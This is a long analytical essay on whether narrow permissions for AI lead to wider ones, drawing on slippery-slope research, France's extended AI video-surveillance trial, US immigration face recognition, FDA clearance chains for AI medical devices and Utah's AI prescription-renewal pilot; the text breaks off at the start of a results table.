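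The fear of B can defeat A even if it is mistaken. Suppose only ten of the 25 reluctant buyers would support B once the cameras were up. B would then fail by 40 votes to 60, so approving A would not lead to B. The moderates may not know this, because their colleagues have never had to vote on the question. To apply the expected-value test, they have to guess how much A adds to the risk of B, and a pessimistic guess is enough to make them vote against A.

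Volokh concludes that a firm barrier against B can help the supporters of A. Gun owners who trusted the courts to protect a right to own guns would have less reason to fear registration, and some might vote for it. Similarly, a ban on face recognition that was hard to repeal could win votes for the bag detector. A promise from the present legislature would be much less reassuring, because the 55 votes for B would still exist the following year.

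Without such a barrier, voters may judge a proposal by the people behind it. Most voters can't work out how a law will affect later votes, but they may know that its main supporters want something more drastic. Volokh thinks it can be rational to oppose even a mildly attractive proposal for that reason. In the legislature above, 30 of the 55 votes for A come from members who want B, so the moderates would have good reason to be suspicious. Volokh accepts that this habit could damage public debate, since people would attack each other's motives. It would also defeat proposals whose radical supporters had no chance of getting any further.

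### What the experiments show

Volokh's article consists mostly of plausible stories with invented numbers. Psychologists have tested parts of the stories about changing attitudes, but *And the next thing you know* (Anderson, 2025) finds only a few lines of research on what drives slippery-slope thinking.

Accepting one case may shift the boundary of a whole category, so that the next case seems to belong too. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports experiments in which people rated a slippery-slope argument as stronger when its beginning and end were more alike. This seems to be because people are more likely to put similar cases in the same category. Their confidence in those category judgements predicted how strong they found the argument.

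The same researchers had published a simple version of the test five years earlier, in *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006). They gave 60 psychology students at Cardiff University a story about Finnish land that could win protected status if it had an "unusually high" number of large animal species. Places with 114 and 149 species had failed, and places with 224 and 259 had succeeded. Thirty of the students had to decide about a place with 179. Fifteen of them had also learned that a place with 194 species had succeeded, and 11 of those 15 said the new place should qualify. The other 15 had learned instead that a place with 218 had succeeded, and none of them said the new place should qualify.

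For the other 30 students, the status of the extra place was still undecided. They rated how convincing they found the argument that protecting it would lead to protecting the place with 179 species. Their average rating was 4 when the extra place had 194 species and 2.6 otherwise. So their ratings roughly matched when other students were more likely to protect the place with 179 species.

This is good evidence for the process that Rizzo and Whitman describe, in which officials compare each case with the last one. It also suggests that the position of the first permission matters a great deal, since a precedent close to the disputed cases changed most people's decisions and one further away changed nobody's. But the groups were tiny, the students made a single decision with nothing at stake, and they had only the words "unusually high" to guide them. A stated threshold of 190 species would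 have left them little to decide.

A second group of experiments shows that people's standards shift with the mix of cases they see. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), Harvard students saw a series of dots ranging from purple to blue and judged whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call some purplish dots blue, even when the researchers had asked them to be consistent and offered $10 to the most consistent participants. In another of the seven studies, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people an itch-causing plant as a cure for itching.

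The reviewers became stricter, though people sometimes use this result to explain why standards gradually loosen. A regulator who behaved like them would tighten up as dangerous applications became less common. Critics of narrow permissions fear the opposite, that intrusive systems will become common and people will stop seeing them as intrusive. Levari and colleagues tested that direction once, by making blue dots more common, and the students did count a narrower range of shades as blue. But that study had only 22 participants and used only dots.

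Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online and analysed data from 51 people. Without feedback, participants called more dots blue as blue became rare, as before. When told after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. A regulator might get one-sided feedback, because it might see many approved systems cause no trouble but never learn what the refused ones would have done. That could make the regulator more lenient, though nobody in these experiments had such feedback. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, add that the original effect seems to appear when people judge women's body size but not men's, so it may not apply to every kind of judgement.

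The best-known evidence concerns the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. Freedman and Fraser (1966) described it in *Compliance without pressure*. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributes the effect to several processes at once, including a wish to be consistent and a change in how people see themselves.

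Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find that the effect is real but modest. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions. At that correlation, if half of all participants agreed to the large request, roughly 58% would have agreed after a small request and 42% without one. The technique also worked only for prosocial requests, meaning those intended to help other people. Ferguson (2024) pooled 217 results from 31,242 people and similarly found that a first good deed reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, where the effect was 0.44 standard deviations. In studies that measured bad behaviour, a good deed made people somewhat more likely to behave badly afterwards, as if they had earned the right to, with an effect of 0.25 standard deviations.

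The bag detector and its extensions might well meet the prosocial condition, because a supplier could present them as ways to help people. The licensing result suggests that legislators who have just voted for strict privacy safeguards might also feel freer to approve something intrusive, though nobody has shown that they do.

Starting with a request that is too large can also make agreement more likely. In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester makes a large request, is refused and then asks for something smaller. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* finds that using the technique has a correlation of 0.14 with what people agree to do and 0.08 with what they actually do. On this evidence, someone who wanted only the bag detector might improve their chances by proposing face recognition first and being refused.

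### From the laboratory to the legislature

The foot-in-the-door effect occurs within one person, who agreed to a first request and wants to be consistent when a second one comes. In *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999), the second request came either immediately or two days later. Laws often change more slowly, and two elections may pass before a legislature considers an extension. New members have no earlier vote to be consistent with. Those who remain must also consider their parties, constituents and lobbyists, and may gain more from opposing the extension than from being consistent.

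The findings on categories should carry over better, because a precedent can influence officials who had no part in making it. These findings probably apply best to regulators and judges who handle a stream of similar cases under vague criteria. Legislators have more chances to notice that a boundary is moving, because they vote on a few large proposals, often after months of argument about how the new one differs from the old.

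Even so, a small effect can matter when a vote is close. In a chamber that splits 55 to 45, five members can block a bill by changing sides. An influence too weak to make any one legislator's vote predictable could still decide the result if it pushes enough of them in the same direction.

None of these experiments tests the mechanisms that work without changing people's opinions. The reluctant buyers among the 100 legislators don't need to feel pressure to be consistent, and a trade association can lobby successfully whether or not anyone's idea of surveillance has changed. Evidence for these mechanisms has to come from budgets, lobbying records and votes. Volokh admitted in 2003 that such research is hard and called for historical case studies, including some where a slippery slope looked likely but didn't occur. He suggested the growth of police surveillance as one subject.

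## Did limited permissions for AI surveillance stay limited?

France is a well-documented case of the growth in police surveillance that Volokh wanted somebody to study. In May 2023 the French parliament allowed AI video analysis at large events until March 2025. After two extensions, the permission now runs until the end of 2030 and can cover railway stations and airports when no event is taking place. The law still forbids face recognition. In the United States, immigration officers began identifying people in the street by their faces without any new law, because they could use a matching service that the border agency had built for travellers.

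### The French trial

The Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a review by the law committee of France's upper house, acknowledges that transport operators and local authorities were using AI video analysis before there was a law on it, although nobody was sure that it was legal. In July 2022 the Cnil, France's data-protection authority, said that software for detecting suspicious behaviour changes surveillance in kind as well as in degree, and that parliament therefore had to decide whether to allow it.

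Article 10 of France's law of 19 May 2023 set up a trial of AI software that could analyse live footage from security cameras and drones. The trial covered sporting, recreational and cultural events whose size or circumstances put them at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It could also cover the area around an event and the public transport serving it. A decree in August 2023 listed eight things the software could look for, including abandoned objects. Its use was limited to the police, the gendarmerie, the fire and rescue services, municipal police forces, and the security staff of the SNCF, which runs the national railway, and the RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport.

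The law barred biometric identification, face recognition, and connecting the software to other systems that held personal data. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The state chose the technology. The prefect, the government's representative in each *département*, had to authorise each use for no more than a month at a time, and the Cnil could inspect.

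Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, to strike the article down. They objected that the trial would continue until 31 March 2025, although the Olympic and Paralympic Games would finish in September 2024, and that it covered events unrelated to the Games. They also argued that the software could not detect some of the things it was meant to detect without processing biometric data.

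The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the article in its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). It found that the software doesn't change how cameras collect images but greatly increases how much information the authorities can extract from them, so the law needed special safeguards. The judges were satisfied partly because the law confined the software to events at particular risk and excluded events where only property was in danger. Under the text, a prefect "may" end an authorisation once the reasons for it no longer apply, but the judges added one reservation, that the prefect must end it immediately.

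The French constitution allows parliament to pass experimental laws with a limited purpose and duration, and the Council described such trials as a way to prepare for possible wider use. Anyone who voted for the trial in 2023 therefore had reason to expect that a wider law might follow. Koops's definition of function creep requires a change that people fail to notice, which is hard to say of a law officially labelled an experiment.

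### What the trial found

Four organisations used the software: the Paris police, the SNCF, the RATP and the city of Cannes. They deployed it 47 times at about 30 events, with some 800 cameras in about 70 places. The whole trial cost around €0.9 million. A committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux evaluated it, and the Sénat reported similar results from its own inquiry:

| What the software looked for | How well it worked |
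|---|---|
| People or vehicles entering a forbidden area | Satisfactory overall |
| People or vehicles going the wrong way | Satisfactory overall |
| Too many people in one place | Satisfactory overall |
| Crowd surges | Uncertain, with very few alerts |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven |
| Weapons | Uneven, and only Cannes tested it |
| Fires breaking out | Very poor |
| A person on the ground after a fall | Very poor |

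The software was best at counting people and detecting where they were and which way they were moving. It was worse at recognising what an object was or what had happened to someone. A supplier might fix this with the more general models that Stanley describes, but those models could also search for many other things. The interior ministry had ruled out software that keeps learning while in use, which may have limited performance but also made it easier to keep the product within the limits of its permission.

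The alerts led to very few interventions. The Paris police sent officers in response to one, and the SNCF responded to seven, mostly for people entering forbidden areas. On those figures, the trial cost more than €110,000 per intervention. The senators reasonably replied that interventions are not the only measure of success, since an alert can also help an operator check a screen and decide that nothing is wrong. But they don't report how often that happened, so the benefit is hard to include in the expected-value test.

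The Olympics were a poor test of the software. There were so many police on the streets that they deterred trouble and could often see a problem without the software's help. The organisers had little time to adjust the software to each camera, and an interior-ministry official had to supervise them constantly. The software ran for 29 days at the Games, but other events rarely lasted more than two or three days. The Vigouroux committee called the operational benefit "limited but real".

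The committee was more positive about civil liberties, concluding that the trial, as designed and carried out, did not infringe them. The Cnil made six inspections during the Games and three afterwards, and told the senators that the deployments generally kept to the permitted uses. In one breach, the Paris police published an authorisation five days after the software started running. The committee also found that the public notices were too discreet for people to understand what was happening.

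This is good evidence that the authorities did not secretly repurpose the software during the trial. It is much weaker evidence of how the public would react to being monitored this way all year, because many of the people on camera probably didn't know about the software.

In February 2025, the senators decided that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the software permanently or abandoning it, so they recommended another trial. Because they had learned so little from short events, they wanted longer deployments away from major events, in clearly defined places with serious security risks. They also wanted more town employees to see the alerts, users to choose their own suppliers, and the ministry to relax its supervision while staff calibrated the cameras.

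The restrictions that had made the first trial acceptable were now cited as reasons to loosen the rules for the second. That can be reasonable, since a badly run experiment may deserve a better one. But the 2023 law required an evaluation without specifying what result would end the trial. Inconclusive results were used to argue for trying the software in more places, while good results would have supported making it permanent.

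### The extensions

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through an amendment to a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck the amendment down on 24 April 2025, after the trial's end date of 31 March had passed. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital-rights group, recalls in a later submission that the Council found no link, even an indirect one, between the extension and the original bill. Because the Council had objected to the procedure, the government could put the extension in a more suitable bill.

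An extension of the surveillance trial was included in the bill preparing for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. In committee, a member of the Assemblée nationale defended the extension by pointing out that the evaluations had reached no firm conclusion, partly because the organisers had been short of time. Parliament had passed the earlier Olympic law only a year before the Paris Games, and the member warned that waiting again would cause the same problems. Parliament renewed the trial until 31 December 2027, more than two years before the Winter Games begin, so the renewal made sense only as preparation or if another renewal was likely to follow.

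The government soon included another renewal in a bill known as RIPOST, which dealt with public order and everyday crime, from illegal raves to the misuse of fireworks. In May 2026, when the trial still had more than nineteen months to run, the Senate voted to continue it until 31 December 2030 and extend it to new places, Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reported.

A committee of the National Assembly deleted the article in June, but an amendment in the Assembly restored it in July. According to Solidaires Douanes (2026), a customs officers' union that opposed the bill, the Assembly passed the whole bill on 15 July. A joint committee of both houses agreed on a final version, which parliament adopted on 21 July. The Constitutional Council approved most of it on 14 August.

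The setbacks in April 2025 and June 2026 show that the extensions were not automatic. In both cases, however, supporters could try again soon afterwards, so opponents could prevent an extension only by defeating every attempt.

### What the 2026 law changed

Parliament rewrote the opening of Article 10 and left much of the rest unchanged, according to the adopted text published by the Sénat. The extension became Article 50 of the final law.

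| | 2023 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2030 |
| Events | Sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk | Those events, and any others at particular risk |
| Other places | Only the area around an event and the transport serving it | Also public buildings and places at particular risk, whether permanently or in exceptional circumstances |
| Longest single authorisation | One month, renewable | One month for events and three months for the new places, renewable |
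| Risks that justify use | Terrorism or serious harm to people | The same |
| Face recognition | Barred | Barred |

The most important change is in the row for other places, because the software can now be used to monitor commuters on ordinary days. The interior minister decides which buildings and places go on the list, so the government can add a station without asking parliament. Başhoruz (2026) reported that the transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, named the Gare du Nord in Paris, the main station in Marseille and the country's airports as places where the trial could run.

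The text Parliament adopted would have let an authorisation for a permanently exposed place last as long as the authorisation for the cameras themselves. La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* reported that the Constitutional Council set a limit of three months, which seems to have been aimed at this clause. La Quadrature du Net says in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that officials can renew these authorisations for as long as the threat persists, so the software could stay almost permanently. The limit at least means that a prefect has to restate the reasons in a new order every three months, and someone can challenge them in court. But if the reason is that a large station is always a possible target, the prefect can truthfully give the same reason in the next order.

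The change to the kinds of event covered attracted less attention. The 2023 law covered sporting, recreational and cultural events. The new text adds other, unspecified "events", which seems broad enough to include a large demonstration. Critics in the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment to exclude political and trade-union protests, but the final article contains no such exclusion.

In 2023, the software's purpose was to secure particular events against the risks of terrorism and serious harm. In 2026, its purpose became preventing those risks wherever the law allows the cameras to be used, and in the newly added places that use no longer has to be linked to an event. The risks that justify the software have not changed. Officials still can't use it only to protect property, and face recognition is still barred. Parliament also wrote a version of the Council's 2023 reservation into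 the law, so officials must now suspend an authorisation as soon as the conditions for it no longer hold.

France's 2023 law lets the government set the list of eight things the software may detect by decree, after consulting the Cnil, the data protection regulator. The government could add a ninth without a vote in parliament, although judges could check that it related to the risks the law covers. It would therefore be easier to add a loitering alert to a system that detects abandoned bags than to add face recognition, which would require a new law.

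The trial also covers only live analysis. Separate rules already let investigators run analysis software on recorded footage during a criminal investigation, according to a report in the Assemblée nationale. Article 10 therefore never covered all the ways the French state could use AI with security cameras, and comparing its two versions can miss changes to other rules.

### The arguments over the extension

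The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, told the Senate that the software was indispensable and had proved itself in several situations. He said it helps operators watching a mass of screens notice when something abnormal happens, and added, "It's only that." The same argument could be made for the stadium's bag detector, and the trial gives it some support. The software detected people in forbidden areas reasonably well, which is clearly useful when someone is on railway tracks.

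Senator Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie accused the government of covertly making the trial permanent. According to Public Sénat, she said the software failed on crowd surges and weapons and was uneven on abandoned objects. This was a little harsh, because the evaluation had called the crowd-surge results uncertain and the weapons results uneven, and three other tasks had gone well. But her criticism is relevant to the government's request, because strong results on three tasks might justify extending those three, but they gave no grounds for using fire detection at the Gare du Nord, and neither did the rest of the evaluation.

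Another senator, Thomas Dossus, complained that parliament kept adding exceptional trials without ever judging whether they were useful. La Quadrature du Net calls the process a strategy of small steps that makes the technology familiar and prevents a real debate about it. The history only partly fits that description. Parliament debated each extension, the Constitutional Council ruled on the trial in 2023 and 2026, and newspapers covered it. But parliament never held a single vote on the whole expansion from the Olympics to year-round use.

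La Quadrature du Net also argues that officials interpret "risk" so widely that it hardly limits them, and gives Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain football matches as examples. These are weak examples, since the organisers of three Taylor Swift concerts in Vienna cancelled them in August 2024 because of a planned terrorist attack. The criticism is stronger for the new places, because almost any busy building could be a terrorist's target, and the minister has no obvious stopping point when drawing up the list.

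### From stadiums to shops

A separate bill by Paul Midy, a member of the National Assembly from President Macron's party, would have let shopkeepers use AI video analysis against theft. In 2023, the Constitutional Council had noted with approval that the Olympic trial excluded risks that threatened only property, which is the kind of risk Midy's bill addressed.

Its supporters used the Olympic trial as a template for amendments in the Assemblée nationale. One stated that it was modelled on Article 10 and required a decree on the training of staff who would see the alerts. A second copied the bar on biometrics and face recognition, the ban on links to other systems and the rule that humans must remain in control. A third presented the scheme as a trial, running until 31 December 2031, solely to prevent theft.

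This is unusually direct evidence of a precedent effect, because the drafters named the law they were copying. It also shows that safeguards can be copied along with a permission. Without the Olympic law, Midy's colleagues might have written a looser bill. But the copied safeguards also made it easier to present the bill as something parliament had already accepted. Parliament's reason for accepting it in 2023 was the danger to people's lives at large events, which didn't apply to the theft of a bottle of perfume.

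In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), the record of the debate, Élisa Martin, who opposed the bill, objected to its phrase "automatic image analysis" and wanted supporters to call the technology algorithmic video surveillance. She predicted that they would go on television and accuse their critics of refusing to protect small shopkeepers. Opponents of the rifle ban in Volokh's example would face the same kind of accusation.

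The Assemblée nationale adopted the bill, but it then stalled. Supporters there tried to add the scheme to RIPOST through an amendment, which the joint committee removed. In September 2026 La Quadrature du Net reported that Midy would have to wait. The feared step had therefore not become law, although most of its wording came from the first permission.

Businesses kept installing this kind of shop software on a large scale despite the refusal to permit it, according to La Quadrature du Net. The group said the Cnil and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had both found the software unlawful.

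### Did the trial cause the widening?

The order of events fits a slippery slope, but the demand for AI video analysis existed before the first permission. Railways and towns were using it before 2023, shops used it without a law specific to them, and France was chosen to host another Olympics. Any of these would have given a government reason to propose something like the 2026 law.

Some explanations from the theory of slippery slopes don't fit this case well. Legislators had not spent much on the trial, since €0.9 million is tiny beside the cost of securing an Olympics and the cameras were there anyway. People also didn't forget that the permission was exceptional, because critics reminded them in every debate.

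The trial gave supporters the Vigouroux committee's finding on civil liberties and a group of official users of the software who all asked for the trial to continue or become permanent. The senators cited both when they recommended an extension. The 2023 law also gave the government a text it could amend, with safeguards that the Constitutional Council had already approved. Drafting a year-round system from scratch would have been legally riskier, and critics could have attacked all of it.

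The trial therefore probably made the 2026 law more likely, even though the same demand drove both. How much more likely depends on what would have happened if parliament had refused in 2023. The Cnil might have forced the railways and towns to stop, and the government might have struggled to make a case without any French results. Or the operators might have carried on in a legal grey area, as the shops did, with no specific ban on their use of face recognition and no committee counting the deployments. In that case, the 2023 permission would have restrained the technology as well as spreading it.

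The French record alone can't separate these possibilities, but a comparison with similar countries that refused such a trial would help. The record does show that face recognition, one feared step, did not follow within three years, despite two successful extensions. Three years is a short time, but the government had a convenient opportunity to weaken the ban on face recognition in 2026 and did not.

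### A border system reaches the street

In June 2025 the technology news site 404 Media revealed, from leaked emails, that a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify was in use by officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people from inside the country. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app tries to identify the person. It can also take fingerprints through the phone's camera.

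The face matching relies on the Traveler Verification Service, which another agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), built to check people entering and leaving the country. Before an international flight, the airline sends CBP a list of passengers. The service gathers photographs of those people that the government already holds from passports, visas and earlier border crossings. A camera at the gate then takes a new photograph, and the service converts it into a numerical description of the face and looks for a match in that small set.

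On the street, an officer has no passenger list to narrow the search, so it has to cover far more people. 404 Media reported from a user manual that the app could draw on about 200 million images. If it finds a match, it can show the officer a name, date of birth, nationality and immigration status information. Fingerprints go to a separate biometric database run by the Department of Homeland Security, the parent department of both agencies.

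A larger gallery produces more false matches. Suppose the service wrongly matches two different people once in every 10 million comparisons (an invented rate, and real systems may do much better). With 300 passengers in the gallery, the chance that a traveller matches a stranger is about 3 in 100,000. With 200 million images, each search would produce an average of 20 false matches. Engineers can require a closer resemblance before the app reports a match, but then it will miss more of the people who are in the gallery. An accuracy test at an airport gate therefore doesn't show how well the same service works in the street.

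404 Media later reported a border official's testimony in an Oregon case where the app had returned two different names for the same woman. These errors are more dangerous if officers trust the app over other evidence. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE had described a match as a definitive determination of someone's status that officers could trust over a birth certificate.

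The protections that applied to face matching at airports don't apply to Mobile Fortify. At airports, US citizens could decline face matching, and CBP said it deleted their new photographs within 12 hours. According to an internal privacy document that 404 Media obtained, people whom officers scan with Mobile Fortify can't refuse, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens. Using a photograph that a citizen provided for a passport in these scans clearly repurposes it.

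In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security over its immigration operations, alleging that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times in the field. That figure comes from the plaintiffs rather than an official count, and it doesn't show how many people officers scanned, since they could scan the same person repeatedly. It is more than two thousand times the number of deployments in the French trial, although each of those deployments could film thousands of people, while each scan with the app targets one person.

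The department says that the app is lawful and that existing legal authorities govern its use. In 1996 Congress ordered the government to record foreigners' arrivals and departures, and it later required the government to use biometrics to do so. Immigration law separately allows officers to question anyone they believe to be a foreigner about their right to be in the country. None of these laws mentions scanning faces in the street. The department's case depends on treating a scan as a new way to do something officers could already do, while its opponents treat it as a different kind of search.

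Democrats in Congress responded with bills. In January 2026 Thompson introduced one that would restrict the app to official border crossings, roughly the matching service's original setting. In February Senator Ed Markey and several colleagues proposed a broader ban on ICE and CBP using face recognition. Opponents in the United States need a majority to narrow a use that has already begun, whereas the French government needed a majority in parliament before it could widen the permission.

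The original permission clearly helped to make Mobile Fortify possible. Because the airport programme already existed, ICE officers needed only a phone app and access to a sister agency's service. Otherwise, ICE would have had to obtain the photographs, buy or build a matching system and connect the two. This illustrates Volokh's point about equipment that is already there.

But ICE wanted face recognition regardless of the Traveler Verification Service. It had already bought access to Clearview AI, a company that collects photographs from the internet, and had searched state driving-licence photographs. The Trump administration's mass deportation campaign then gave it a strong reason to identify people quickly. Without the Traveler Verification Service, ICE would probably have found another way to scan faces in the street, though perhaps later, at greater expense and with fewer Americans'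 photographs to search. The members of Congress who had voted for biometric checks to find foreigners who overstayed their visas would then have had more chance to object before the scanning began.

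## Does one medical AI approval lead to the next?

The French legislators who wanted AI cameras in shops copied the Olympic law. This kind of copying is routine in American medical regulation, because a company can get a new device onto the market by showing that it resembles an old one. Medical devices are therefore where we should most expect one narrow permission to make the next easier.

### How a device inherits its approval

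The usual route is called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company picks a device already legally on the US market, called a predicate, and tries to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its own device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two devices must have the same intended use. They can use different technology, as long as the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions and the company's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the new device, and another company can then use it as a predicate.

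Two other routes have stricter requirements. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires the company to prove safety and effectiveness directly. De Novo is for lower-risk devices with no suitable predicate, and a device authorized this way can serve as a predicate for later ones. AI companies rarely need either route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that, of 691 AI devices from 1995 to 2023, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and 3 through premarket approval. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of heart-scan software, later counted 1,016 devices, 97.1% of them cleared through 510(k). The FDA's public list had passed 1,200 by mid-2025, so today's total is probably a good deal higher.

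Three software products that flag hospital scans show how a chain of predicates grows. In February 2018 the FDA authorized Viz.ai's ContaCT through the De Novo route. ContaCT checked brain scans for a blocked large artery, which can cause a stroke, and notified a specialist if it detected a possible blockage. Later that year another company, Aidoc, used ContaCT as the predicate for BriefCase, which checked for bleeding inside the skull. In 2019 Aidoc used that product as the predicate for a version of BriefCase that checked for blood clots in the lungs.

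Each comparison was reasonable, because all three programs move urgent scans up the queue and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. But BriefCase, the lung program, examines a different organ from ContaCT, on a different kind of scan, for a different disease, so evidence that ContaCT can find a blocked artery in the brain is almost no evidence that BriefCase can find a clot in the chest.

This resembles the slippery slope that Rizzo and Whitman describe, in which officials compare each case only with the previous one. The FDA's testing requirements give some protection against it. Aidoc had to test each version on suitable scans, and when the FDA let ContaCT onto the market, it also set testing requirements for every later device of the same type.

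A fixed requirement matters because performance can decline along a chain of devices even if the task stays the same. Suppose the first device catches 95% of cases, and the FDA accepts any successor that comes within two percentage points of its predicate. The fifth successor could catch only 85%, even though every device passed. If the FDA also required every device to catch at least 90%, the third successor, at 89%, would fail.

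### What the predicate studies found

Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. They compared the devices' tasks along each predicate network and looked for recalls. More than a third of the devices originated from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task changed frequently from one device to the next, which the researchers considered a safety concern. Only a few recalls might have involved the AI itself.

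A non-AI predicate can make the comparison less informative, although it doesn't make an AI device unsafe. Suppose a company has a program that doctors use to measure tumours by hand, and it uses that program as the predicate for one that measures tumours automatically. The intended use is the same, but the automatic program could do badly on patients who differ from those in its training data. The manual program doesn't have this risk because it had no training data.

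The FDA's 510(k) route clears a device by comparison with an earlier one, called its predicate. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that the 155 AI devices cleared this way in 2024 had 141 different main predicates. Of these, 50 did not use AI, and 137 had themselves come through 510(k), so most of the new devices were compared with a device that had also been cleared by comparison. These chains can grow quickly. Where several of the 2024 devices shared a predicate, it had typically been on the market for only about a year and a half.

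Critics could argue that this system lets companies rely on precedent instead of proof, since only six of the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting* had reported a randomised trial. That number is weak evidence that standards fall along a chain, because the 510(k) route doesn't normally require a trial from any applicant. ContaCT, the first device in its chain, relied on a study of 300 scans, which was also the median sample size among the devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting* that gave one. To show a decline, researchers would have to compare the evidence behind early and late devices in the same chain.

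There is better evidence that inadequate testing causes problems. MedTech Dive reported that a study of 950 AI devices, led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, linked 60 of them to 182 recall events. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This supports requiring more testing for every device, regardless of its place in a chain of approvals.

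### Updates and off-label use

An AI company usually wants to keep improving its model after clearance. Under the ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new application. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market of artificial intelligence/machine learning-based computer-aided detection* identified eight products whose makers had gone back to the FDA with improvements by June 2022.

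Since December 2022, US law has also let companies get changes approved in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The company lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. For example, the maker of a lung-clot detector might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, and promise to release the update only if it still catches 92% of clots in a fixed set of test scans. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make that change without applying again. It couldn't use the plan to add a tumour detector, because that would be a new use.

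These plans limit one of the three routes to a dangerous use, the one in which a product changes while its permission stays the same. The law also stops updates from lengthening a predicate chain unnoticed. If another company later uses the lung-clot detector as its predicate, it has to compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes made under the plan. A plan can still miss problems that its tests don't measure. An update could catch 92% of clots overall but do worse on small ones, and nobody would find out unless the plan required a separate check for small clots.

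Doctors can go beyond the cleared purpose without any update to the, software. The FDA controls what companies sell and how they promote it, but it generally leaves the practice of medicine to doctors and the states that license them. A doctor may therefore use a device off-label, for a purpose the FDA hasn't cleared. This can help patients with rare conditions, for which no company would pay to seek clearance. It can also happen by habit, as when a radiologist who has worked with BriefCase for a year might start to treat a scan without an alert as a healthy one, although the FDA cleared the software to speed up urgent cases and not to rule out disease.

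Off-label use is hard to count because nobody has to report it, but marketing leaves more of a record. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the advertising for 119 devices with their clearance summaries. For 15 of them (12.6%), the two didn't match, and some companies were advertising AI features that the FDA hadn't cleared. The mismatches concerned whether a device used AI, so they don't show how many companies promoted new medical uses.

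### Utah's prescription pilot

The FDA's chains grew out of many separate applications, whereas Utah has planned its steps. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with a company and the relevant regulator to suspend particular state rules while the company tests a product. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance* notes that early agreements covered a mental-health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement that allowed Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions. The company's health chatbot had already held more than 14 million conversations.

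The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the AI renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle. The AI checks a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and any recent change in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can send a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to a pharmacy. If they don't, it must pass the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

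Renewing prescriptions is a single task, but it covers many areas of medicine. The pilot began with about 190 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants, contraceptives and treatments for heart failure and dementia. The harm from a wrong renewal ranges from usually negligible for a vitamin tablet to possibly fatal for a blood thinner.

Human review was to shrink in three stages. Doctors would check every renewal before it reached the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and after it reached the pharmacy for the next 1,000. From then on, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month.

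If 250 cases produce no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals. This follows from a common statistical rule that when *n* cases produce no error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The 250 cases might also include hardly anyone taking a particular drug. Utah later required 250 checked prescriptions for each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The original drug list has at least nine classes. If the groups match those classes, doctors would check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group could leave the first stage.

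After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit either, as its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page explains. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found possible weaknesses. Results from the first five months followed, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

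| What the AI did | What the doctor thought | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
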